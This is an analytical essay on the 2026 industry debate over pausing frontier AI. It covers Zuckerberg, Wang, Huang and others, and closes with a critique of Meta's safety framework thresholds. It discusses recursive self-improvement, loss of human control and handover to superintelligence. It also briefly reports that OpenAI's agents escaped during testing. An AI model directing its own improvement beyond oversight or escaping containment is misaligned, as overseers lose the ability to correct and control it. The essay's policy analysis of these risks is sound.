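Zuckerberg also objected to delay on national grounds, writing that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk, and that a lead of even two months was "incredibly valuable". But he added that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to reduce new risks may be safer.

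To avoid delays, he proposed that leading labs give the government technical staff and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could then start protecting critical systems before the model was finished. They would see the model earlier than under a review at release, but could not hold it back.

Meta was also giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them. Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to decide alone, and that an industry-wide version of the process "would be helpful". As he described it, the directors' power covers releases, so it would not stop Meta from training a model. He acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how independent its directors can be of him.

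#### Self-improvement

The last argument in Zuckerberg's essay, about recursive self-improvement, is in tension with his later opposition to coordination. He wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not let its system direct "a substantial amount" of computing power towards self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". But a system allowed to do this, he added, might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and then outweigh everyone else combined.

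If only one system achieved the hundredfold gain, it would outweigh all the others combined once it ran on more than about 1% of the world's computing power. For a share f, this requires 100f > 1 − f, or f > 1/101.

Zuckerberg proposes that several labs and cloud companies build enough computing power to devote what they need "to remain competitive" to self-improvement and still commit the significant majority to people's own goals. He added that labs should watch self-improving systems carefully and, at any sign of harmful behaviour, "coordinate and adjust appropriately". This is roughly what *Coordinated Pausing* proposed, a coordinated response with a trigger. He did not say what counts as a sign or who would call the labs together.

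### The September argument, step by step

In mid-September, days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Zuckerberg replied on X without naming Amodei or Anthropic. Three reports quote the post at length: Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) and Business Standard. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

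1. People won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so labs have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models. Trust and alignment are becoming the qualities that set good agents apart, and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind".
2. Companies face "significant liability" if their systems cause harm.
3. Every lab therefore has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at whatever pace safe training requires, and it can act without waiting for others.
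4. Meta did this when it held back Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to make it safer and more secure. He stressed that "we didn't call for everyone else" to go first.
5. Labs can make AI safer by committing "the significant majority of compute" (computing power) to serving people, instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Meta has made this commitment and other labs can too.
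6. Using independent evaluators and advisers is good practice, and Meta's AI division already does so in several areas. There should be "a larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators".

Kitson reported that Silicon Valley figures close to the White House endorsed the post. He read the sixth step as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, which some people accuse of favouring evaluators it has close links to. Having more evaluators, with fewer ties to the companies, would improve on Amodei's plan. But Amodei had offered evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and the job of reporting incidents, while Zuckerberg did not specify what his evaluators would see or whom they would report to.

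Zuckerberg was blunter in an interview with NBC News later that month. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He said a lab that sees problems should take the time it needs "internally". He thought there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and complained about rhetoric "filled with doom".

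Zuckerberg accepts that one company may slow or pause its own work when it finds a problem, but he rejects an agreement among companies about how fast to go. He repeated this in interviews in October, according to *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The article reports that he said labs should treat safety as part of their daily work and not as a reason to stop development, which sounds less open to a pause than what he told NBC.

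Zuckerberg is open to some common rules. In August he supported continued export controls on chips, which slow foreign labs, and he liked the idea of an industry-wide version of Meta's board process. But in the week of 17 August he told Trump by phone that he opposed a proposal for an independent regulator to test advanced models before wide deployment, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg privately told Trump he opposes the White House’s* (2026), which summarised Business Insider and POLITICO. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and several senior US officials favoured the regulator, which would be modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

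### Facts, judgements and promises

The first two steps, that customers avoid misaligned agents and that courts make AI companies pay for harm, are factual claims that can be checked. In August, Meta itself agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle US states' claims that it had misled consumers about the harm its social networks might do to children. But such a payment may come long after the harm, and the argument works only if companies fear the cost early enough to change their plans.

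In the third step, Zuckerberg makes a moral judgement, that labs have a responsibility to train their models safely, and two more factual claims, that they can slow down and that they have an incentive to be careful. Hardly anyone would deny the responsibility or the ability, and Amodei would also agree about the incentive. He and Zuckerberg disagree about whether that incentive is strong enough to outweigh what a company would lose by being late when safety and speed conflict. Zuckerberg shows that labs have a reason to be careful and concludes that they will be careful enough, but his only example is the Muse delay.

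The two incentives also protect different people. Customers care whether an agent serves them, so someone who uses one to cheat others may be satisfied with it. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person reach their own goals, within legal and safety limits. This leaves mostly those limits and liability to protect third parties.

Neither incentive has much effect on models that a company keeps internal. A system used only to design the company's next model has no customers to disappoint, and outsiders cannot sue over a danger they have not heard of. In August, Zuckerberg had described powerful models that labs keep for themselves as the most dangerous case, but the market pressure he relied on in September is weakest for those models.

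Even if every lab is conscientious, each would set its pace by its own estimate of the danger, and the estimates would differ. The lab that worried least would go fastest, perhaps because it had underestimated the danger. An agreement among labs could stop the most optimistic lab from setting the pace for the rest, though it would not improve anyone's estimate.

The fifth and sixth steps are promises or recommendations, along with a report of what Meta already does. They could improve safety even if the argument about incentives fails. Whether they do depends on their terms, which the September post described in little detail.

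### Does "we didn't call for everyone else" answer Amodei?

The rebuke is fair, because Anthropic had not promised to slow its own models while others went ahead. A company that says it would slow down if everyone else did has a convenient excuse for continuing, and Zuckerberg could point to something Meta had done.

The delay is much weaker as an answer to Amodei. He claims that a company that slows alone loses ground to rivals who keep going, and so cannot slow for long or by much. That claim allows for some delays, and one of a few months shows little more than that Meta could bear the consequences on that occasion.

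Meta held back Muse's release until 8 September, but in early August Zuckerberg was telling Heath that much stronger models were close. Work on capabilities, which Amodei wants to slow, was evidently continuing during the delay. The delay is therefore no evidence that any company would slow that work on its own.

Competition may have cut even this delay short. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* cites three unnamed people who said that Zuckerberg ordered the release because a start-up's rival agent was taking off. Meta disputes that.

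Zuckerberg has often described the disadvantage of being late. In 2025 he said that a company that built too slowly would be out of position. In August 2026 he said that a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable" and that a lab that held back on self-improvement would fall behind. These statements are consistent with Amodei's premise. If two months matter so much, a lab that finds a problem needing a year of work has a strong reason to do less than that.

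He does have a reply, which is that labs that neglect alignment will fall behind. If so, careful labs win customers from careless ones, so slowing down to improve alignment is not a sacrifice and nobody needs protection from competitors. The claim is probably true of faults that customers notice, such as an agent that spends their money without asking. For faults that customers can't see, he would need to explain why the careful lab doesn't fall behind for the reason he gave in August, that it put too little into self-improvement.

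### The pledge on computing power

Zuckerberg came closest to proposing a slowdown himself when he asked labs to commit most of their computing power to serving people. That would leave less computing power for recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei most wants to restrain, and so would presumably slow it. Wang later put the call more strongly, saying Zuckerberg had asked all labs, "including our own", to use the "vast majority" of their computing power for people and customers. This is a common standard for the whole industry, but unlike with Amodei's limits on pace, each company would adopt it voluntarily and judge its own compliance.

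The pledge gives no number, so a company could use 30% of its computing power for self-improvement and still use a majority, perhaps a "significant" one, to serve people. The pledge also covers only the share, so if a company's total computing power quadruples and the share stays the same, the amount that goes to self-improvement quadruples too.

By Zuckerberg's own reasoning, a small share of the world's computing power could be enough for one system to outweigh everyone else. In the example of a hundredfold gain, the system needs only about 1%, which a company that owned a tenth of the total could supply by assigning a tenth of its own. In Zuckerberg's account, this doesn't happen because several labs reach self-improvement at about the same time or rivals quickly copy the gains. Both are possible, but the pledge doesn't bring either about.

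It is also unclear what counts as self-improvement. In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that an AI engaged in it is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". Under that definition, a team that used AI agents to write most of the code for its next model would not be engaged in self-improvement, provided the team chose the goals. It is unclear whether training that model would count as serving people.

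Hyperdimensional's November 2026 essay *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, explains why the distinction matters. He thinks people must never let AI control the development of its successors with little or no oversight. But he regards using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice, and fears that alarm about handing over control will lead to rules against that practice. If Meta's pledge covers only handing over control, it restricts the company very little today, since no company admits to doing that. If it also covers using AI to improve AI, the commitment is substantial, because it may apply to much of the recent progress in AI.

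The essay also reports a study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics pointed out that the published study was heavily redacted and that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster. Still, if people choose the research and AI does more of the work, progress can speed up a good deal without any lab breaking a narrow pledge.

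### Critics and interests

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, called the August essay a "facile, self-serving manifesto". He wrote that people in a fantasy series can at least recognise a dragon, whereas everyone struggles to imagine the end state of AI, partly because daily life still feels much the same. Roy L. Austin Jr., formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that he found the vision optimistic, empowering and refreshing "at first glance".

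Newton's charge of self-interest has some merit. PPC Land noted that Zuckerberg never used the word "advertising" in the essay, though Meta earned $59.36 billion from it in a single quarter. Meta's businesses depend on reaching billions of people, so a philosophy in which safety comes from putting AI in everyone's hands suits the company well. The pledge on computing power probably suits it too, since Meta already needs a lot of it to run social networks and may count that as serving people. This doesn't make his argument about the concentration of power wrong, but it does make his sincerity, which few people can judge, a poor reason to accept it.

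### Alexandr Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang published an essay on X that began "Superintelligence is arriving." It was prompted by a claim from Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which many mathematicians consider the hardest open problem in their field. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote that nobody had yet checked the proof, while The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cited a Scientific American report that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid.

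Wang's reasoning starts from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to do very well on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. He thought the hardest AIME problems already demanded more intelligence than most engineers or business people need for their daily work. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang believes models at that time lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical execution, and that two years of work on these gaps produced today's coding, hacking and agent abilities. He expects the same to happen at a higher level. He thinks AI research is far less demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis, so he expects models to automate it and then improve themselves in "clearly superhuman" ways.

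This last inference is open to doubt. A proof can be checked on paper or by computer, but a new idea in AI has to be tested in training runs, which take time and computing power. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. LeCun would add that mathematics is one of the fields that suit language models best, so success there is weak evidence of success in other fields.

Wang's warning is much starker than Zuckerberg's. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Zuckerberg had written in August that letting an AI system direct its own goals was "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the balance of power favoured people.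 Wang does not say that spreading such systems widely would be enough to keep humans in control.

He also called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to build it safely. He wanted people to think about how the technology progresses, as well as about safety, alignment and security. He said a good outcome was possible but would probably require "the whole industry" to depart from its "default path". Much of this is close to Amodei's position, and it is difficult to reconcile with Zuckerberg's view that each lab can manage alone. An industry can change course without a formal agreement, but Wang didn't explain how it would. The Free Press Journal noted that he also didn't say whether Meta was on the default path.

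Later the same day, Wang moved back towards Zuckerberg's position in another post. He wrote that he was proud Meta had delayed Muse "for months" and been a leader on "the SI Accords", and he repeated the call on computing power. The Associated Press had reported in September that this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was voluntary and provided for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Zuckerberg's September post had only recommended evaluators, so by citing the accord Wang went further than he had on outside scrutiny. Meta had signed the accord within days of Zuckerberg telling NBC that the industry did not need to coordinate. Zuckerberg's statement is consistent with the signing if he meant coordination on pace, which the accord does not limit.

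Wang wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and many others in the industry said the same that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter on AI, agreed with them but thought the declaration was no use by itself, writing that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He argued that once a superintelligence exists, people will face strong pressure to give it control, and all the known alternatives will look worse in some way. He thought it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for even an aligned one.

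## Other executives, and who makes the argument from China

In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia reached much the same conclusion as Zuckerberg, that a company with a problem should slow down by itself and the industry as a whole should not. Huang once gave China as a reason against an industry-wide slowdown, but left it out a few days later. None of the six steps in Zuckerberg's September argument depends on a rival country. The people who give China as their main reason are mostly others, and some who share their worry about China want a slowdown anyway.

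### Jensen Huang in August and September 2026

Huang cannot use LeCun's argument that today's AI is weak, because he told analysts on Nvidia's 26 August earnings call that for many tasks "we've already achieved AGI", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. He also described agents that review their work after each run and update the file of skills they will use next time. But he disputes that companies will lose control of such systems.

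He set out his view on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the investors who host the All-In podcast. President Trump phoned during the interview, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and suggested that opposition to it might come from China. Huang answered, "We're not going to let that happen, sir" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*).

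Huang was more measured when speaking for himself. He praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, but thought such predictions had no basis in science. He said laboratories could slow down without the government if they felt their company was out of control. Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* quotes him: "Pausing, pacing, those are all voluntary things they could do." According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*, he also said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

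The Korean news site iNews24 reported more of Huang's reasoning in *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못* (황, 2026). He wanted companies to take real control problems seriously, but did not think such problems showed that AI itself was uncontrollable. He thought they arose because research laboratories were turning into engineering organisations that run large products. His remedy was ordinary engineering, such as finding the cause, improving the process and monitoring more closely. He also did not expect recursive self-improvement to run away, because he said laboratories already use AI to develop AI and test each version before releasing it. Like LeCun's rule about products, this argument does not cover what happens during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

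In the same week, Huang said at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, "We don't need any new laws," because market forces were already enough. According to Business Today's *If you're not confident... don't release it*, he said a company should not release a product if it was not confident in the product's safety, and should pause, fix the problem and continue if it felt development becoming uncontrollable. OpenAI had done roughly this after the July break-in.

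On 18 September CBS News published an excerpt from an interview with Huang, due to air two days later, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. The interviewer asked whether slowing down might hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Huang replied, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." He added that "we" should never ship products that were unsafe or not ready. He also said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, but disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026).

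Huang returned to the subject the following week with Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and podcast host. According to *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026), he told Klein that laboratories should not ship models they cannot control, and he supported the use of auditors. On 25 September, TechSpot's *AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* reported that Huang went further, concluding that a laboratory should shut down if it said there was no way to contain its experiments. That would also apply to a company's work before release.

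#### Did his position change?

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argued that Huang had said "weeks" earlier that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, which is close to what supporters of pacing want, and then told CBS the opposite. But reports by Business Standard and Stanciuc place the earlier remark at the summit on 14 September, four days before the CBS statement, not in August. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Huang had also disagreed with a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared.

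The two statements are also compatible. In one talk at Dreamforce, he said that companies should run as fast as they can and that a company losing control should pause. In the CBS interview he made the first point and a weaker version of the second, about unsafe products. He then made the second point more strongly than before, saying that laboratories unable to contain their work should close. His rule stayed the same, but he stressed different parts of it for different audiences.

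Huang's confidence about the danger did change. At the summit he called predictions of catastrophe unscientific, which is a claim about the evidence. Four days later he made his own prediction and put the chance at zero, which is harder to defend than most estimates. Dina pointed out that the laboratories themselves don't use that figure. It also answers only part of the worry. Coxon had warned about the end of the decade, but another researcher who resigned put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Business Standard, and most of that period falls after 2030. Huang also recalled that earlier forecasts of AI soon replacing radiologists and entry-level workers did not come true. Those failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, including his.

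His rule also depends on the word "feel", because a company pauses when its own managers conclude that it has lost control. The most worrying cases are those in which the managers have not noticed. Auditors would help, and Huang supports them. So he and Zuckerberg both accept outside checks on a company but not outside influence over its speed.

#### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia has more to lose from a slowdown in AI than most companies. Data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July, or about 93%. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia CEO defends AI financing push, says risks remain low*, also reported that Nvidia had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was providing $105 billion in financial support for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI is expected to occupy, and had partnered with Wall Street firms to arrange up to $500 billion for data centres. Its shares fell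 3.4% on the day of the All-In Summit, as investors worried that spending on AI might slow.

When asked about the risk of lending to young companies, Huang said that if one of them failed, Nvidia could reassign the computing equipment to other customers. This is a fair answer about a single company's failure, but reassigning equipment would not help much if every customer slowed down at once, as Amodei proposes.

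But a slowdown might hurt Nvidia less than investors feared. Companies need chips to run models for customers as well as to train them, and Huang estimated in August that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using AI directly. Nvidia's executives also said that supply, not demand, was limiting its growth. If companies trained new models more slowly but sold more work by existing agents, Nvidia could keep selling every chip it could make for some time. It also owns part of two laboratories whose chief executives want pacing.

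Hong (2026) reported in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* that Huang had suggested AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" and call for a slowdown have reasons they do not give. Huang's own argument is open to the same objection.

### Who says that a halt would help China

The best-known early statement came from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. In April 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter because "it will simply benefit China". He thought people might be understating AI's dangers, and he wanted industry leaders to meet quickly and agree on guardrails. The letter was addressed to all laboratories, so his objection depends on the assumption that Chinese ones would have ignored it, which was a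 reasonable guess.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He believed that the Chinese Communist Party saw AI as a means of controlling its population and would try to spread that vision abroad. He proposed that American and Western companies develop AI as hard as they could, and adopted Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose". Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008, and shareholders re-elected him in May 2025.

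His essay shows how much the argument depends on comparing the danger from China with the danger from AI itself. He had earlier called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", because a machine has no wish to live or to harm anyone. Once he dismisses that danger, China becomes the greatest risk almost by default. The essay doesn't explain how to weigh the two dangers if both are real. Its argument would also count against safety testing, which takes time he says the West doesn't have.

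Alexandr Wang described AI competition in military terms while he was still running Scale AI, which sold data and AI services to the US armed forces and to AI laboratories. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he published a full-page letter to the president in the *Washington Post* with the message "America must win the AI war". He asked for more government investment in data and computing power. He did not discuss a pause, but a government that thought it was in a war would be unlikely to agree to one. His later statement that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path" sounds very different from the letter.

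The change is smaller than it looks, because Wang had already written about restraint. In March 2025 he and Schmidt, two of the people most associated with the argument from China, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned the United States against a crash programme to build superintelligence first. It argued that if one country tried to gain a monopoly, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and might sabotage its data centres. The paper proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, on the model of nuclear weapons.

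The heads of AI laboratories have used the same premise, mostly in arguments about policies other than a pause. In January 2025 Amodei argued for restrictions on chip sales in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay prompted by the success of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. He wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". Altman told a Senate committee that May that requiring government approval before a company released a powerful model would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and that the United States was not far ahead. He was opposing a licence rather than a pause, although a licence can also cause delays.

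Zuckerberg's warning in August 2026 about delaying American releases by a month came closer to the original argument. Huang had come close in 2025. After the *Financial Times* reported in November that he expected China to win the AI race, he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to race ahead. At the All-In Summit he also said that China was using its many engineers and its manufacturing base to catch up quickly, according to the Korean report by 황.

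Trump made the same argument in its simplest form, posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in the week of Amodei's essay.

### Four versions of the argument

These people fear different losses, and a pause would affect each of them differently.

In the first version, the country with the better AI gains a military advantage. Wang's letter and Amodei's essay both make this argument. It is the most serious version, because even a brief decisive advantage in war or cyberattacks might have effects that can't be undone. But it supports haste only in the capabilities that matter to armed forces, and only if they adopt new models quickly. Its strength also depends on how long the pause would last and how far ahead the United States is, which researchers can estimate.

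The second version concerns markets, and Huang is its main proponent. In October 2025 he complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025). He said that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology. Nvidia lost that market because of American export controls and the wider trade dispute, not a pause. A pause in training would let American companies keep selling their existing models and chips, though customers might eventually turn to a better Chinese product.

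The first two versions also lead to opposite policies. Executives who fear China's military, such as Amodei, want to keep advanced chips out of China, and Zuckerberg also supports export controls. Huang wants to sell chips there. His position is coherent if dependence on American chips gives Washington influence over Chinese AI, but those chips would also help Chinese laboratories catch up. An executive's claim that a policy "helps China" is therefore unclear unless he explains what kind of help he means.

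A third version of the argument is about standards. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate hearing where Altman also testified that the winner of the race would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Zuckerberg had told investors in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's success, that one open-source model would become the global standard and that it ought to be American. Developers who learn to work with one company's tools are slow to change, so an early loss could last. But this argument is mainly about distribution and price, so it is a better reason to release good open models, which Meta had largely stopped doing by June 2026, than to train more powerful ones without a pause.

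The last version of the argument, that nobody could verify a pause, applies to a joint pause, while the other three are objections to the United States stopping alone. If China really stopped as well, the United States would give up nothing to it, so anyone who rejects a joint pause on these grounds has to show that China would cheat or refuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a moratorium between states because armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and carry on itself.

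This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own proposal. Deterrence by sabotage works only if each government can detect a rival's dash for superintelligence early enough to stop it. Large data centres are hard to hide, and spies can learn a good deal about the rest. A government that could see that much could also detect many breaches of a pause. The paper responds that a treaty needs the threat of force behind it. That claim is more about enforcement than verification, and it does not rule out a pause that governments enforce.

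Smaller breaches would still be hard to detect. A laboratory can improve a model by changing its training method or by using AI agents to do research, without building anything visible in satellite images. A limit on how quickly models improve, which is closer to what Amodei wants, would probably be harder to verify than a rule on very large training runs.

### Why Huang's CBS answer goes further

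When a CBS interviewer offered Huang the argument from China, he said the United States should go as fast as it can whatever anybody else does. Taken literally, this means he would reject a slowdown even if China had agreed to one and inspectors could confirm that it was complying, so his answer does not fit any of the four versions.

That makes his position stronger, because evidence about Chinese models cannot refute it. But it is also harder to defend, because he gives up the most persuasive reason for not slowing down, which is that others will not. He has to show instead that moving fast is better in itself, and his case for that rests on his low estimate of the danger and his confidence that each company will stop when it needs to. He may have been speaking loosely, since he had given China as a reason at the summit four days earlier. Zuckerberg, at least, has said that an American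 lead of more than a few months might change his mind.

### From the same premise to a slowdown

Amodei shares most of the premise but still wants American companies to slow down. He thinks that if the United States is ahead of China, and export controls keep it ahead, its companies can use some of that lead to work on safety without falling behind. He therefore sees export controls and a slowdown as complementary, while Huang rejects both.

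Altman has moved further. In 2025 he called prior approval disastrous. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he was asking for regulation and for a compact between Washington and Beijing. He said that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google. Altman was still competing with Chinese laboratories, and he need not have changed his mind about that rivalry, because countries that did not fear each other's progress would have little reason to negotiate limits on it.

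Schmidt has never endorsed a general pause. In a December 2024 interview on ABC, he said it was crucial for America to stay ahead of China, but also that people should think seriously about unplugging a system once it can improve itself. He apparently did not think a halt triggered by that capability would let China win the race. But the leading laboratory would probably have to stop first, so the objection he raised in 2023 would apply to this kind of halt too.

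All of these people accept that stopping alone has a downside. They disagree about how large it is, how it compares with the danger from AI, and whether governments could reduce it by making rivals stop too. In 2023, Schmidt and Andreessen mainly addressed how large it is. The people who now want a slowdown mostly disagree with them on the other two questions.

| Person | Role at the time | Date | What he rejected | Main reason | Did he accept a company's own halt? |
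|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | April 2023 | Six-month pause | Limits on research hold back knowledge | Only for a product that proves harmful in a trial |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive, Google | April 2023 | Six-month pause | It would benefit China | In 2024 he suggested unplugging self-improving systems |
| Marc Andreessen | Investor and Meta director | June 2023 | Restrictions on developing AI | China might dominate AI | Not discussed in his essay |
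| Alexandr Wang | Chief executive, Scale AI | March 2025 | Moratorium between states | Nobody could verify or enforce it | Not then; in 2026, at Meta, he praised the Muse delay |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | May 2025 | Government approval before release | It would harm the US lead | Yes; OpenAI interrupted training in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | September 2026 | A slowdown that lets China overtake | Danger from authoritarian governments | Yes, if nobody could build AI safely |
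| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | September 2026 | Industry-wide coordination on pace | Each laboratory has enough incentive | Yes |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | September 2026 | Industry-wide slowdown and new laws | Companies can control AI, and market forces suffice | Yes, if it is losing control |

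## What Meta's written policy says about stopping development

Zuckerberg's advice that a laboratory should take the time it needs when it sees a problem does not specify what counts as a problem or how serious it has to be. Meta was more specific in February 2025, when it published the conditions under which it would stop developing a model. It reworded them in April 2026. The promise dates from an AI summit in Seoul.

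### The commitments signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, had agreed to the governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. A company would develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

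This halt is conditional on thresholds that each company sets for itself, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and each company judges whether its own model has crossed them. A company could therefore technically keep the promise by setting thresholds that no model would ever reach. The commitments offer modest protection against this by saying that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that a company must publicly disclose and explain any change in its approach.

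### "Stop development": the 2025 framework

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit. It covers six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write "threat scenarios", which describe how someone could use a model to bring it about. In one of them, a model breaks into a company's fully patched network without human help, for much less than criminals would charge or in a short time. Meta then tests how far its model would make each scenario possible and gives the model one of three ratings:

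- **Moderate.** The model would not give significant uplift towards any scenario, meaning that it would not help an attacker much more than existing tools do. Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. The label is "Do not release", and only a core research team has access.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The label is "Stop development".

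Whether Meta would have to stop depends almost entirely on the phrase "uniquely enable", which Meta defined to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. If a team of expert hackers could carry out the attack unaided, or a rival's model would serve just as well, Meta's model cannot be critical. Meta also measured uplift against existing resources, which included other companies' AI models. So the more dangerous those models became, the less likely Meta was to have to stop. The rule would mainly have constrained the first company to build a dangerous capability, while Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors.

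The rating also depended on how Meta planned to release the model. A model that is too dangerous to offer as a download may be manageable if it runs only on Meta's servers, where the company can block requests and close accounts. Meta could therefore take a model out of the critical category by keeping it on its servers. This makes sense when the danger comes from users, but it does nothing about harm that occurs before release.

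The ratings also left a gap. Meta reserved the high rating for models that do not enable any scenario and the critical rating for models that uniquely enable one. A model that enables a scenario another model also enables fits neither description. Meta would presumably have rated it at least high, but the text doesn't require that. Such cases become more common as several companies reach similar capabilities.

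#### The four steps at the critical level

The label "Stop development" sounds final, but it introduced a procedure. Meta would pause development of the model, limit access to a small number of experts, and take these steps:

1. Reduce the risk to the moderate level as far as possible.
2. Run a new exercise with experts to find out whether any other barrier still stands between the scenario and the catastrophe.
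3. If there is a barrier, add new threat scenarios that describe it to the framework, assess the model again and give it the appropriate rating.
4. If there is no barrier, keep looking for mitigations, and do not develop the model further until adequate ones have been identified.

The third step allowed Meta to change the standard after a model had failed it, and Meta wrote that the model could then move down to the high level. This step has a reasonable purpose, since someone who can design a pathogen may still be unable to produce it in quantity, and a scenario that covers only the design would then overstate the danger. But Meta would be writing the new scenarios while an expensive model was on hold, the people involved would know which answer allowed work to resume, and no outsider had to approve the revision.

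Meta defended this approach by arguing that if its model does not uniquely enable an essential step on the path to a catastrophe, that step "is still a barrier". This doesn't follow, because a rival's freely available model may already have removed the barrier.

A model can also make a successful attack much more likely without removing any barrier. Suppose an attack requires three independent steps, and a group has a 5% chance of managing the first, 20% the second and 50% the third. Its chance of success is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A model that raises the first figure to 50% raises the chance of success tenfold, to 5%, although the group might have succeeded without it.

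The fourth step was the real halt. It ended when Meta had *identified* adequate mitigations, and the text did not require them to be in place and working. It also applied only to the model in question, so Meta could have begun training a different one.

### "Develop with Mitigations": the 2026 framework

Meta replaced this policy on 7 April 2026 with version 2, under a new name. The main differences between the 2025 text and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are these:

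| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Label at the critical level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
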